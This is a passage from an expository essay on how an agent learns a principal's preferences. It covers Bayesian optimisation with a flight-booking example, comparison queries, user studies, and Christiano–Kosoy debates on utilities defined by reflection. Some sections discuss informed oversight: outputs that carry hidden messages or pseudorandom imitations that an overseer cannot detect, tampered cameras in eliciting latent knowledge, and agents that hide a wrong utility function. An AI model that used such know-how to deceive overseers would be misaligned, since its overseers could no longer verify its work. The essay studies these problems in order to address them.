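| 11:00 | 55.3 | 11.9 | 1.4 | 67.2 | 79 |
| 14:00 (already asked) | 65.0 | 0 | 0 | 65.0 | 65 |
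| 15:00 | 64.6 | 6.4 | 2.4 | 71.0 | 77 |
| 16:00 | 62.6 | 11.9 | 3.6 | 74.5 | 86 |
| 17:00 | 59.6 | 15.8 | 4.0 | 75.4 | 91 |
| 18:00 | 56.5 | 18.2 | 3.8 | 74.7 | 93 |

Expected improvement is the most common rule. If f* is the best answer so far, asking about x improves on it by f(x) − f* when that is positive and by nothing otherwise. With Δ = μ(x) − f*, the average of this improvement is

EI(x) = Δ Φ(Δ/σ) + σ φ(Δ/σ),

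where Φ and φ are the cumulative distribution function and the density of the standard normal. For the 17:00 flight, Δ = −5.4 and EI = −5.4 × 0.367 + 15.8 × 0.376 = 4.0. This is the highest value for any flight, so the agent asks about 17:00, although it expects her to like that flight less than the one at 14:00. Expected improvement is the value of information for an agent that will only book a flight it has asked about. A related rule, the knowledge gradient, drops this restriction and measures how much the highest prediction for any option should rise.

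Under the upper confidence bound rule, the agent asks about the option with the largest μ(x) + √β σ(x), where β controls how much uncertainty counts. With √β = 1 it would choose 17:00, and with √β = 2 it would choose 18:00. Srinivas and colleagues explain why neither term is enough alone. An agent that follows only the prediction tends to get stuck near an early success, which here would mean trying 15:00 next. An agent that follows only the uncertainty would spread its questions over the whole day and choose them without using the answers.

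Thompson sampling explores through randomness instead of adding a bonus for uncertainty. The agent draws one random function from its current beliefs and asks about the option where that function is highest. Its chance of asking about a given flight therefore equals the probability it currently assigns to that flight being the best one.

Suppose the agent asks about the 17:00 flight and the traveller gives it 70 points. Refitting the surrogate raises the prediction for the 16:00 flight from 62.6 to 70.1 and cuts its standard deviation from 11.9 to 3.0. Expected improvement is now highest for the 16:00 flight, so the agent asks about it next.

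Apart from Thompson sampling, these rules look only one question ahead. Frazier reports that when a rule plans further ahead, the error and extra computation often outweigh the benefit.

### What the regret bounds guarantee

Srinivas and colleagues proved that the upper confidence bound rule finds good options under stated assumptions. They measure its cumulative regret over T questions,

R_T = Σ (f(x*) − f(x_t)),

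where x* is the best option and x_t is the option in question t. If there are finitely many options, then with probability at least 1 − δ,

R_T ≤ √(C T β_T γ_T) for every T.

C depends only on the error variance when utilities are scaled so that their prior variance is at most 1. The maximum information gain γ_T is the most information that T answers could provide about the function.

The proof has three steps. First, β is large enough that, with high probability, every true utility lies within √β σ of its prediction at every step. Second, the agent picks the option with the highest upper bound, and that bound must be at least f(x*), so the regret of one question is at most 2√β σ(x_t). Third, a question with a large σ provides a lot of information. γ_T limits the total information, so if it grows slowly, the agent can't keep asking about very uncertain options for long.

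For the squared exponential kernel in d dimensions, γ_T grows only as fast as (log T)^(d+1), so the average regret R_T/T falls to zero. The best option the agent has asked about is at least as good as the average one, so its utility approaches that of x*. *Improved Regret Bounds for Gaussian Process Upper Confidence Bound in Bayesian Optimization* (Iwazaki, 2025) tightened the bound on R_T to about √T, ignoring logarithmic factors. At that rate, halving the average regret takes about four times as many questions.

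The theorem's value of β is conservative in practice. For the 11 flights, with δ = 0.1, it gives √β = 3.8 at the third question. Srinivas and colleagues got better results in their experiments when they divided β by five, which would reduce √β here to 1.7.

The guarantee depends on f being smooth. *Gaussian Process Upper Confidence Bound Achieves Nearly Optimal Regret* (2025) calls it "hopeless" to look for meaningful guarantees without some assumption about f. The agent must know the kernel and the error variance, and f must be a random draw from the corresponding process. When the options form a continuous range, the slopes of such draws must also be bounded with high probability. The squared exponential kernel meets this condition, but the Ornstein–Uhlenbeck kernel does not, because its draws are jagged almost everywhere. Another version of the theorem allows f to be any fixed function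 whose roughness, as measured by the kernel, is below some limit.

The no-free-lunch theorem corresponds to the special case where the utilities of different options are independent. Then γ_T grows in proportion to T as long as the agent keeps asking about new options, and the bound becomes 2T√β. For the flights, this would allow an average regret of more than seven prior standard deviations, so the bound would be useless as a guarantee.

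### When the principal only compares

González, Dai and colleagues (2017) gave the name *Preferential Bayesian Optimization* to the version of the method that uses only comparison queries. The surrogate is still a Gaussian process over utilities, but the agent never observes a utility. It usually assumes that

P(x over x′) = Φ( (f(x) − f(x′)) / (√2 τ) ),

which is Thurstone's model with the same noise variance τ² for every option. González and colleagues used the logistic model instead.

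With numerical answers, a normal prior and normal errors combine into another normal distribution, so the formulas for μₙ and σₙ² are exact. A comparison lowers the probability of every function that gives the loser the higher score, which leaves a skewed distribution. This distribution soon becomes too complicated to compute with, so most methods replace it with a normal one. The Laplace approximation centres the normal distribution on the most probable utilities and matches the exact distribution's curvature there. Variational inference adjusts a normal distribution until it is as close as possible to the exact one. *Preferential Bayesian optimisation with Skew Gaussian Processes* (2020) keeps the skewed distribution and draws random functions from it.

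Part of the calculation does have an exact solution, as Wu and Gardner (2026) show in *Knowledge Gradient for Preference Learning*. If the agent's current beliefs are normal and it then learns that the principal prefers x₁ to x₂, the new expected utility of any option x is

μ(x) + (φ(t)/Φ(t)) × Cov[f(x), f(x₁) − f(x₂)] / S,

where S² = Var[f(x₁) − f(x₂)] + 2τ² and t = (μ(x₁) − μ(x₂))/S. Suppose the traveller's first answer is that she prefers the 14:00 flight to the 8:00 flight, and she makes no errors. Then t = 0, the first factor is 0.798, the covariance for the 14:00 flight is 346 and S = 26.3. Its expected utility rises from 50 to 60.5, while that of the 8:00 flight falls to 39.5.

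The standard deviation of each flight's utility falls only from 20 to 17, whereas a numerical score would have reduced it to zero. *Preferential Bayesian Optimization with Crash Feedback* (2026) notes that acquisition functions have to change because an option's utility can remain very uncertain after the agent has asked about it. Wu and Gardner use their formula to compute the knowledge gradient of a pair exactly, given the approximate normal beliefs. A simpler rule picks the pair whose better member has the highest expected utility. If the answers contain no errors, this pair also has the highest knowledge gradient.

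González and colleagues point out a problem with choosing the pairs whose answers are hardest to predict. If the traveller likes two flights equally, she is equally likely to choose either however often the agent asks, so the agent may keep returning to that pair. It should instead choose pairs where its estimate of the probability of each answer is uncertain, because asking again reduces that uncertainty.

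### Tests with people and simulated users

Li, Liao and Holz (2025), in *Efficient Visual Appearance Optimization by Learning from Prior Preferences*, tested how much a good prior helps. Their 36 participants adjusted 12 parameters of photographs, including brightness and contrast, to match a theme such as "warm" or "vintage". In each round, participants picked the best of 25 versions, and the agent generated the next 25 from that choice. One group of 12 started without a prior. For the other two groups, the agent also used the first group's surrogates. It gave more weight to those that agreed with the new user's choices, and gradually reduced the weight of all of them.

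| Starting point | Rounds until satisfied (average) | Satisfied within 15 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| No prior | 9.54 | 76.57% of trials |
| Earlier users with the same themes | 5.86 | 97.40% |
| Earlier users with different themes | 7.41 | 95.83% |

The averages leave out the trials in which the participant was never satisfied. Since most of those were in the group without a prior, the table probably understates the prior's benefit. A smaller test, in which ten people adjusted the lighting of a virtual room, gave a similar result: 4.05 rounds with a prior for the same themes and 6.85 without.

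A prior helps because a search without one starts with more or less random questions. *Efficient Human-in-the-Loop Optimization via Priors Learned from User Models* (2025) identifies this as a cause of slow progress and proposes learning the prior from models of users.

A language model could also supply the prior. The simplest way is to replace the constant m(x) with the model's estimate for each option. If it estimated that travellers in general would give the 17:00 flight 30 points, and left the other options at 50, that flight's predicted score after the first two answers would be 39.6 instead of 59.6. The agent would then be less likely to ask about 17:00, so it might take longer to discover that this traveller likes late flights. Dong and colleagues and Huang and colleagues replace the statistical surrogate with a language model, which estimates what the principal wants from the conversation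 so far. This removes the need for a kernel, but nothing then guarantees that the uncertainty is accurate, and the regret bounds no longer apply. The lack of these guarantees can matter a great deal, as in Dong and colleagues' test where questions carried a penalty and asking did worse than not asking.

In *Evaluating Deep Human-in-the-Loop Optimization for Retinal Implants Using Sighted Participants*, Schoinas, Rastogi and colleagues (2025) used comparisons to tune a simulated implant that produces spots of light. Seventeen students each compared 60 pairs of images of a digit, while an agent adjusted 13 parameters that describe how an individual sees the spots. In each pair, one image used the best settings so far and the other used the settings least certain to lose to them. Afterwards, 16 of the 17 students preferred the tuned images to those from two encoders without personal tuning.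 When the researchers added errors of up to 300% to the assumed brightness thresholds, all 17 still preferred the tuned images, though less strongly.

The participants agreed with a simulated user from earlier work in only about half of the comparisons, which is about what chance would produce. The simulated user preferred the image with the smaller pixel error, but people evidently judged the images by something else. The final pixel error was 0.27 with people and 0.07 in the earlier simulations. A simulation that shares the surrogate's assumptions can therefore make a method look more accurate than it will be with real principals.

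Simulated users can still show whether choosing questions carefully is worth the effort. *Interactive Preference Learning of Utility Functions for Multi-Objective Optimization* (Dewancker, McCourt and Ainsworth, 2016) allowed ten comparisons per performance measure and checked how well the learned function ranked 10,000 options. Random questions did better than uncertainty-based ones for three of four linear utility functions. In one case, the rank correlation with the true function was 0.85 for random pairs and 0.78 for the pairs with the most uncertain difference. Uncertainty-based questions did better for all five nonlinear functions, though mostly by small margins. The test measured the ranking of all the options, so it gives little evidence of how quickly each method would find the best one.

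Other recent work aims to get more information from each question. Rajagopalan, Dutta and colleagues (2026), in *Personalized Image Generation via Human-in-the-loop Bayesian Optimization*, help people reproduce a picture they have in mind but can't describe. Pairwise answers provide too little information when the user answers only about 50 questions, so the user picks one or more favourites from a larger set. Choosing one image out of 25 can provide up to 4.6 bits, compared with one bit for a pair. Thirty volunteers judged the final images, and the method did better than five alternatives. *Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Bayesian Preference Inference* (2025) applies active pair selection to training AI systems on human judgements.

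### Many dimensions

Frazier puts the usual limit for Bayesian optimisation at about 20 dimensions. The squared exponential kernel shows why. If two plans differ by one lengthscale in a single parameter, the correlation between their utilities is 0.61. If they differ by that much in each of 12 parameters, the correlation is exp(−6) = 0.0025, and for 20 parameters it is 0.00005. Unless the lengthscales are long, each answer is informative only about plans almost identical to the one queried.

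Regret bounds worsen in the same way when the function is not very smooth, as *Consequences of Kernel Regularity for Bandit Optimization* (2025) also concludes. The Matérn kernels have an adjustable smoothness ν, and Li and colleagues used ν = 5/2 for their photographs. Iwazaki's √T rate covers this kernel only in one dimension. In d dimensions, the older bound grows as T^((ν+d)/(2ν+d)), again ignoring logarithms. With 12 parameters, halving the average regret could take about 110 times as many questions, even with numerical answers. This is an upper limit, and the participants in the photograph study were usually satisfied much sooner. However, they were looking for a result they liked rather than the best possible one.

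One remedy is to search fewer dimensions. Rajagopalan and colleagues vary a small number of transformations inside the image generator instead of the pixels. Another is to search near the best option found so far. *Local Preferential Bayesian Optimization* (2026) adapts this approach to comparisons. Local search needs fewer questions, but it may settle on a good option and miss a much better one elsewhere.

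### A wrong kernel

The two answers about flights lead to very different predictions for 17:00 if the agent assumes a different lengthscale.

| Lengthscale | Prediction for 17:00 | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 50.2 | 20.0 |
| 3 hours | 59.6 | 15.8 |
| 10 hours | 72.0 | 3.4 |

With a lengthscale of one hour, the agent has learned almost nothing about 17:00 and will have to ask about nearly every flight. With a lengthscale of ten hours, it confidently predicts that the rise from 8:00 to 14:00 continues into the evening. If the traveller would give the 17:00 flight 50 points because it lands after the last train, this prediction is wrong by more than six standard deviations. An agent that stopped asking here would book the 18:00 flight, which has an even higher predicted score (73.4) but also lands after the last train.

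The agent can estimate the lengthscale by choosing the value that makes the answers so far most probable. Frazier also describes adding a prior that discourages implausible values, or averaging the predictions over many lengthscales. Two or three answers provide very little information about the lengthscale, so the estimate then depends mostly on the prior. No single lengthscale fits a utility function that changes slowly all day and then drops sharply after the last train.

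### Changing preferences

Bayesian optimisation normally assumes that the utility function stays the same during the search. Ou, Mayer and colleagues (2026) warn in *Rethinking Opinion Measurement Interfaces for Human-in-the-Loop Optimization* that people may change their objective as they go, even if they only make comparisons. They tested six ways of answering with 360 people and recommend letting users rank several options and show how far apart they are. These answers contain more information, but the optimisation still assumes a fixed function.

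Suppose the traveller first gives the 14:00 flight 65 points, then learns that a meeting has moved and gives it 45. If the agent assumes that answers have random errors with a standard deviation of 5, it treats the change as noise. It now predicts 55, with a standard deviation of 3.5, although neither of her scores was close to that. The formula for σₙ² doesn't contain the answers, so two contradictory answers reduce the uncertainty as much as two that agree.

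The agent could include the time of each question in the kernel, so that older answers gradually lose their influence. It would then have to repeat some questions even when her preferences had not changed. It could also compare each new answer with its prediction and, if the difference is too large to be noise, ask her what has changed.

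## Utility functions that are known but too costly to evaluate

An agent can have the complete definition of a utility function and still be unable to work out what a plan is worth. Suppose the traveller gives her agent the utility function as a program that simulates a trip hour by hour and returns a score, and each run takes a week. Scoring all 1,048,576 plans would take about 20,000 years.

A principal who can only answer questions is opaque in a different way, because no amount of computing can replace her answers, whereas the program's code already determines its output. Bayesian optimisation works in both cases, since the agent can fit a Gaussian process to 30 week-long runs just as it would to 30 value queries. However, it needs at least a few evaluations, and some utility functions have definitions so demanding that nobody could complete even one evaluation.

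### A utility function defined by reflection

*A formalization of indirect normativity* (Christiano, 2012) proposed a function of this kind. "Indirect normativity" is the philosopher Nick Bostrom's name for specifying what is good by describing a process that would find out. In Christiano's version, a program simulates a person who deliberates in a virtual environment for a very long time and then outputs a utility. He didn't consider this an adequate way to control AI, but as far as he knew it was the first precise goal that would not obviously lead to terrible consequences if an AI pursued it without restrictions.

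Arbital's *Indirect decision theory* gives a shorter definition. The utility U(w) of a world w is how good the principal would judge w to be after an idealised process of reflection, and the agent should take the action a with the largest

E[U(w) | do(a)],

where do(a) means that the agent takes action a. The definition doesn't require people to have a utility function already, which Christiano doubts, because it constructs one from what they would conclude. But the agent can't run the reflection, and the principal can't report its result because she hasn't done the reflecting.

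### Uncertainty about a known computation

The reflection program has one definite output, but an agent that can't run it has to treat that output as uncertain. Researchers call this logical uncertainty. Someone without a computer has the same kind of uncertainty about the trillionth decimal digit of π. Standard probability theory requires the correct digit to have a probability of 1 from the start, because the definition of π logically implies it. The theory therefore doesn't allow a probability of 1/10 for each of the ten digits, even though that seems reasonable.

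Christiano and Kosoy discussed this kind of utility function, U, on the Intelligent Agent Foundations Forum around 2016. Kosoy worried that exactly predicting a very long deliberation might be infeasible, and that it would be hard to say what counts as a valid approximate prediction without specifying the goal in some other way. Christiano also assumed that exact prediction was infeasible, but he wanted a system that chooses the action with the highest expected U, given its uncertainty about U, rather than one that tries to predict what the deliberation would produce.

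An agent that acts on the most likely utility function can choose differently from one that has the same beliefs but maximises expected utility. Suppose both agents think there is a 60% chance that the traveller would conclude, after years of reflection, that adventure matters most, and a 40% chance that she would put safety first. A mountain trek is worth 100 if she favours adventure and −200 if she favours safety, while a city break is worth 70 either way. The first agent books the trek, which has an expected utility of 0.6 × 100 − 0.4 × 200 = −20, while the second books the city break.

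Christiano thought that people can already pursue such goals. Someone asked to maximise the output of an elaborate reflective process could make an honest attempt, and meanwhile gather resources and stay alive, which would be useful whatever the output turned out to be. Kosoy disagreed, arguing that people learn to judge mathematical statements from examples with short proofs or refutations, and would judge arbitrary statements very poorly. Christiano accepted that the best possible predictions were almost certainly unattainable for such a goal, but thought that trying "to the best of their abilities" would be good enough.

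A reader of the 2012 proposal raised the separate problem that an agent might use up everything within its reach to compute the output. Maximising expected utility would prevent this only if the agent could predict that the reflection would lead to the conclusion that this was bad, which seems one of the easier conclusions to predict.

### The best prediction an efficient algorithm can make

Kosoy's own research offers a standard for beliefs about computations. Let f be a function with values between 0 and 1, and let the questions x come from some probability distribution. A predictor P is optimal if, for every efficient algorithm Q,

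E[(P(x) − f(x))²] ≤ E[(Q(x) − f(x))²] + δ,

where δ becomes negligible as the questions get longer. "Efficient" here means, roughly, that the running time grows no faster than a polynomial in the length of the question. An optimal predictor can still be inaccurate. If no efficient algorithm can extract any information about f(x) from x, the optimal prediction is simply the average value of f.

Every function has an optimal predictor, but in general the predictor needs "advice", information that someone has to compute in advance and can be as hard to compute as the function itself. Kosoy concluded that agents with arbitrary utility functions could physically exist but nobody could feasibly build them.

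The advice is unnecessary for functions that Kosoy calls generatable, meaning that one can efficiently sample pairs (x, y) in which the average y for a given x is f(x). Such pairs are ordinary training data for supervised learning. Sampling them can be easy even when evaluating f is hard. For example, multiplying two large primes gives a product together with its factors almost instantly, but recovering the factors from the product takes far longer. *Bounded Solomonoff induction using optimal predictor schemes* applies the idea to predicting the next bit of a sequence produced by a random program with limited running time, though Kosoy had not worked out the proof of one step in detail.

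It doesn't seem possible to generate training data for Christiano's reflection program. Each training pair would need a correct utility, and the only evident way to get one is to run the program, which is too costly.

### Imitations that no efficient test can expose

Christiano showed that even an optimal predictor may be useless for choosing actions, using a toy model in which bad responses are indistinguishable from good ones. The model assumes that one-way functions exist, which are easy to compute but which no efficient algorithm can invert except on a negligible share of inputs. If they exist, so do pseudorandom generators, which stretch a short random seed into a longer string that no efficient algorithm can distinguish from a truly random one.

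A simple version of the model uses a generator G that turns a 128-bit seed into a 256-bit string. Define the utility of a string y by

U(y) = 0 if y = G(s) for some seed s, and U(y) = 1 otherwise.

The agent knows this definition completely, but evaluating it by brute force means trying 2¹²⁸ seeds. The agent can still make training data easily. Half the time, it tosses 256 coins and labels the result 1; otherwise, it picks a random seed, runs G and labels the result 0. G can produce at most 2¹²⁸ of the 2²⁵⁶ possible strings, so a string of coin tosses gets the wrong label with probability at most 2⁻¹²⁸.

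A surrogate trained on these pairs can become as accurate as any efficient algorithm, which means it predicts about 0.5 for every string. If its predictions were noticeably higher for coin tosses than for imitations, it would be an efficient test for telling them apart, and no such test exists. Suppose the agent uses the surrogate to choose between tossing coins, which has a true utility of 1, and running G, which has a true utility of 0. The surrogate predicts about 0.5 for both, so the agent has no reason to avoid the imitation, even though whoever ran G knows the result is worthless.

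Arbital's *Informed oversight* describes the general problem, which also affects approval-directed agents. If an overseer rewards an agent according to an estimate of U, maximising the reward is equivalent to maximising U only if the estimate is efficient relative to the agent, which roughly means that the agent can't foresee the estimate's errors. This is hard to achieve even when the overseer is smarter than the agent, because the agent knows how it produced its output.

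Christiano's own example was a principal who would be very unhappy if an output contained a secret message, encoded so that the output looks ordinary. Some ways of producing outputs predictably include such messages and should get a low score. The principal knows exactly what she objects to, but she can't distinguish these outputs from harmless ones.

Christiano found this example unsatisfying because hiding a message takes more work than writing an ordinary text. His novelty example avoids this problem, since copying an obscure work is easier than creating a new one. But a principal can expose a copy by searching through everything the agent might have copied, which is laborious but far easier than trying 2¹²⁸ seeds. Christiano wanted a plausible case in which the bad output is easy to make and practically impossible to expose. Kosoy tried to construct one from networks of numbers, though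 she wasn't sure it worked. In her example, a rearranged copy of a given network is worth 0, and a genuinely different network that passes the same numerical test is worth 1.

### One-way functions in late 2026

Nobody has proved that one-way functions exist, and a proof would also show that P ≠ NP. A stronger assumption about hardness failed in October 2026. The exponential-time hypothesis concerns 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether a logical formula made of three-variable clauses can be true. It says that for some constant c > 0, every algorithm for 3-SAT takes at least 2^(cn) steps on formulas with n variables. OpenAI refuted it with an algorithm whose running time, according to Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), is a polynomial factor times

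2^O(n log log n / √(log n)).

Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) refutes the hypothesis too, with a deterministic algorithm that an internal Claude model discovered.

The toy model still holds under both results, because a one-way function only has to resist polynomial-time algorithms and the new running time is far above any polynomial. With base-2 logarithms and the hidden constant set to 1, the exponent for a million variables is still 0.97n. *Did OpenAI just break a fundamental rule of computer science?* (Popular AI, 2026) also notes that the refutation doesn't establish P = NP or provide a practical shortcut for every hard problem.

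Some stronger assumptions about one-way functions are false. Computational Complexity reports a related result on simulating machines that guess an answer and check it. This result implies that inverting a function can't require 2^(cn) steps if a standard machine can compute the function in time proportional to its input length n. The failure of a hypothesis that supported many other results is also a reason to be somewhat less confident in unproven hardness assumptions generally.

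If one-way functions did not exist, an efficient algorithm could usually recover the seed, and the toy model would fail in theory. It might still hold in practice, because a principal with an hour of computing time can't expose an imitation that takes a year to detect, even if the detection algorithm runs in polynomial time.

### Situations that come with a scoring procedure

Kosoy first thought that a generatable U was enough to avoid the problem, because one can add imitations labelled 0 to the training data. Christiano replied that this trains a predictor to make an honest effort to predict U, but doesn't train an agent to make an honest effort to maximise it. Kosoy agreed and proposed a stronger condition. An efficient sampler must produce a situation x together with a program p that can score any response y, and the scores must be right on average:

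U(x, y) = E[p(y) | x].

She called such functions sequentially generatable. The agent chooses the response after seeing x, and p has to score whatever response the agent chooses. With a merely generatable function, the sampler also chooses the response, so it can pick one whose score is known.

In the travel example, the sampler could invent a traveller by drawing 20 random weights, then simulate ten of her past bookings, including her mistakes. The agent sees only the bookings, x, and proposes a new plan, y. The program p contains the invented weights and scores the plan by adding up the weights for its features. Without p, calculating the plan's expected utility would require averaging over every set of weights that could have led to those bookings. A single score from p is a noisy estimate of that average because different travellers can make the same bookings. The noise averages out over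 many cases.

The agent can therefore practise on millions of invented travellers, get a score for each of its proposals, and train a surrogate on those scores. If the agent finds a kind of plan that the surrogate overrates, p scores those plans lower on average than the surrogate does. Training on these scores then makes the surrogate more accurate for the plans the agent was about to propose.

Kosoy's proposal for learning human values has the same form. The sampler draws a sequentially generatable utility function V, builds a "teacher" that pursues V, and records the teacher's behaviour. The agent studies the record and responds to a situation, and V's scoring program evaluates the response. The whole task of inferring what the teacher wants and acting on it is therefore also sequentially generatable.

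The function in the toy model doesn't meet the condition. If p's scores lie between 0 and 1 and average exactly 0 for imitations and 1 for other strings, then every run of p must give 0 for an imitation and 1 for any other string. A single run would then distinguish G's outputs from coin tosses, which no efficient algorithm can do.

Kosoy later argued that an optimal predictor would be enough if the agent's policy were deterministic. The predictor could then rerun the policy on x, identify y as its output, and use whatever information the policy used to produce it. Imitations go undetected in the toy model because the seed is random and secret. However, her argument relies on searching through all possible programs, which she called grossly inefficient in practice.

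Christiano accepted that sequential generatability was the right condition, but doubted that human preferences satisfy it. Even with a complete description of someone's utility function, an agent might be unable to evaluate it on the actions it is considering. Kosoy's working hypothesis was that it isn't meaningful to consider agents with arbitrary utility functions, though she allowed that the admissible class might be larger than hers. The hypothesis is hard to accept as it stands, because people care about things they can't detect, such as a lie they never discover.

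### Training cases as complex as people

Inventing travellers with 20 weights is easy, but Christiano objected that learning what real people want would require the sampler to invent agents and worlds as sophisticated as real ones, because a real person would otherwise be unlike anything in the training data. He expected powerful AI to arrive before anyone could simulate something even vaguely human-like, since such a simulation would itself be a powerful AI.

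Kosoy answered that the invented people need only be as complex as the agent's own model of people. Christiano thought the requirement was much stricter, because the agent must also be unable to distinguish the invented people from real ones. An AI can see that people solve Sudoku puzzles even if it can't solve one in a human-like way itself, so invented people who couldn't solve them would stand out. The same is true of any ability that is easier to check than to imitate.

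She replied that a sampler can give the people it invents the answers in advance. For Sudoku, it could fill in a complete grid, delete most of the numbers, and let the invented person pretend to find the solution. Christiano offered random logical formulas as a counterexample, because formulas built around a known solution look different from random ones. Kosoy pointed out that some random formulas have no solution, so it isn't clear how an observer would recognise a good solver. Christiano suggested using formulas that have a solution two thirds of the time and asking for solutions to at least 500 out of 1,000. About 667 would have one, so a perfect solver would almost never fail.

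Kosoy also gave a more general answer. As far as she knew, an agent might be able to learn only from models it can sample, but if some method of generalising took it beyond those models, the same method would plausibly extend what it had learned about values too. Christiano granted that arguments of this kind hold in the limit, but said they have "no teeth" in the applications that matter unless the training cases are as complex as the real one. His objection seems stronger in practice. Language models have since made it much easier to invent people, but invented people can still judge differently from real ones, as the simpler simulated user in the retinal implant study did.

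Christiano later tried to make the required predictions easier. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) studies how to get a predictive model to reveal what it knows, for instance that a future looks good because someone has tampered with the cameras. It also defines utility through the answers of people living in the real world under their AI's protection, who can delegate the question step by step to future people like themselves. Christiano argued that any AI capable of seeking power should be able to make the predictions this requires.

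A commenter objected that the chain might lead to futures the AI considers very improbable and therefore can't predict well. Christiano also doubted that the strongest form of the idea could work. The future people might realise that something in their past had gone wrong but keep quiet about it, because reporting it would lead the AI to choose a different future without them. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which published the 2021 report, still lists among the things it needs a mathematically well-defined way of scoring outputs or states of the world, "even a slow and impractical one".

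### Checking the surrogate's errors

When a utility function takes too many resources to evaluate routinely, a surrogate helps only if someone can check its errors. This is straightforward with the week-long simulation, because the agent can run it on the plan the surrogate ranks highest. If the true score is much lower than predicted, the agent refits the surrogate and tries the next candidate.

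The agent can't run such a check on a reflection that would take centuries. It can test whether its surrogate predicts how the traveller's first reaction to a plan changes after a week's thought. A good result is evidence about longer deliberation only if people keep changing their minds in similar ways, and nobody can test that assumption over centuries.

In the toy model, checking the surrogate's average accuracy doesn't help. The surrogate predicts 0.5 for every string and half of the test strings are worth 1, so its predictions are perfectly calibrated but give no information about which string to choose. The principal has to check how the agent produced its output. She could toss the 256 coins herself, give the agent the results, and verify that it returned the same string.

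## Modelling preferences or learning approved behaviour directly

An agent has to question its principal to build a surrogate, and question her further to check it. It could try to avoid both steps by learning which actions she approves of, without modelling what she hopes to get from them. It would still have to learn how she judges its possible next actions, but nothing else about her.

### Arguments for an explicit surrogate

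Learned preferences can still apply in situations where previously approved actions no longer do. Suppose a flexible ticket is worth 8 to a traveller and a standby ticket 6, and then the airline's new schedule raises the value of standby to 9.2. An agent that has asked how much she values getting home tonight rather than tomorrow can work out the new value and switch to standby. An agent that has only her old ratings of the two tickets will keep buying flexible ones until she objects. Planning raises the same difficulty, because a planner must score futures that nobody has experienced or rated.

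Judging a result is also often easier than producing it. If the traveller wants a round trip that visits each of 20 cities once, using only direct flights, anyone can check a proposed route by looking up 20 flights. Finding one is harder. There are about 61 quadrillion possible routes, and although some methods avoid trying them all, no known method has a running time that grows only polynomially with the number of cities. An agent that learns the test and then searches for a route that passes it may have much less to learn than one that learns good routes from examples. The reverse is true in the toy model with the pseudorandom generator, where producing an imitation is easy but no efficient test can recognise one.

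Finally, the principal can inspect an explicit surrogate. If the additive surrogate gives a sea view 12 points and she doesn't care about the sea, she can correct that one number. The agent can also use the surrogate for counterfactuals, such as the strike that ruled out every flight. A neural network with millions of weights is much harder to read, but the agent can still feed it invented plans and compare the scores.

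### A theorem about world models

Sufficiently capable agents may be unable to do without models of some kind. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, consider an environment with finitely many states, each reachable from every other, in which action a in state s leads to state s′ with a fixed probability P. The agent sees the whole state, receives a goal and chooses actions. A goal can be a sequence of sub-goals to reach in order, or a choice between such sequences, and its depth is the number of sub-goals in the longest one. Suppose that for every goal up to depth n, the agent's chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best achievable. Its choices alone then determine an estimate P̂ of every transition probability, with

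|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ).

These estimates make up a world model, which anyone who can query the agent can extract.

The method resembles a standard gamble, with the agent as the respondent. To find the probability P that a standby passenger gets home the same night, one could give the agent a goal that it can meet either by getting home that night on at most k of n standby trips or by doing so on more than k. If the agent's first action commits it to one of these options, that action shows which it is more likely to achieve. The k at which its choice switches is close to nP. For P = 0.5, a perfect agent's choices reveal P to within 0.1 at depth 51. An agent with only a quarter of the best possible success rate gives the same accuracy at depth 201.

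Richens and colleagues tested a simplified version in a random environment with 20 states and five actions. It recovered the transition probabilities with a low average error, even though every agent they tested failed completely at some goals. The theorem doesn't extend to agents that pursue only immediate results. Even an optimal agent of this kind needs no world model, because its behaviour puts no bounds on the transition probabilities. The proof also requires the agent to see the whole state, a restriction that *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) aims to remove.

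None of this shows that the agent contains a model of someone else's preferences. Planning derives behaviour from a world model and a goal, and inverse reinforcement learning derives a goal from behaviour and a world model. Richens and colleagues derive a world model from behaviour and a goal, so they supply the goal themselves. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) likewise describes knowledge of how states change and what actions lead to, which is separate from knowledge of what the principal wants from those consequences.

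A model of the environment can include the principal's behaviour without identifying her preferences. If her answers are among the states, an agent that can reach long sequences of goals involving those answers must be able to predict them. But this is a model of her behaviour, and Armstrong and Mindermann showed that behaviour is compatible with any reward function. Richens and colleagues also stress that their proof establishes only that the model exists, not what the agent uses it for, so an agent could predict her approval perfectly and use the prediction to sell her things.

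### Approval-directed agents

In 2014, Christiano proposed an agent that chooses well without modelling outcomes. He calls the principal in this role the overseer. For each available action, the agent estimates the rating that the overseer would give it if she considered it at length, then takes the action with the highest estimate:

a* = argmax E[rating of a].

An agent with a surrogate û for the utility of outcomes would instead maximise Σ P(outcome | a) û(outcome). The first formula contains no outcomes, so consequences matter only through the overseer, who should rate one action above another if she expects it to turn out better. The agent therefore takes an action only if it looks good to both the agent and the overseer. If she can't see why a sacrifice wins a chess game, she may rate the move poorly, and then the agent won't play it.

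The overseer's ratings have to work like expected utilities, as the answers to value queries do when an agent uses them to choose under uncertainty. Suppose the agent thinks that a bridge has a 1% chance of collapsing, and the overseer knows whether it will. If she rates the best action 1 and every other action 0, driving across has an expected rating of 0.99 and taking a detour 0.01, so the agent drives. If she instead rates a safe crossing 1, a detour 0.999 and a crossing that ends in collapse 0, driving still has an expected rating of 0.99 but the detour has 0.999, so the agent takes the detour.

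Christiano expected this agent to keep most of the benefits of pursuing goals. Arbital's *Approval directed agents* explains how it could outperform the overseer whose judgement it depends on. The ratings are hypothetical, so she can "think" in depth about each of billions of small decisions a second, with powerful computers, many assistants, hindsight and a very long time. Each agent could also help her oversee a more capable successor.

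The main claimed advantage of approval-directed agents is that their mistakes do less harm. An agent with a slightly wrong utility function pursues it with all its ability and has a reason to hide the error. If an apathetic overseer rates actions superficially, an approval-directed agent acts without much care, and she soon notices. Its designers don't have to decide in advance what it should do in unforeseen situations, and it will accept changes to its own design if she approves of them. Even a crude model of her would predict that she disapproves of being killed. This argument is strongest when the agent has few actions to choose from. An agent that chooses the highest-rated of a very large number of actions will tend to pick one whose predicted rating is too high, just as it would with a surrogate for outcomes.

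### Is approval just another goal?

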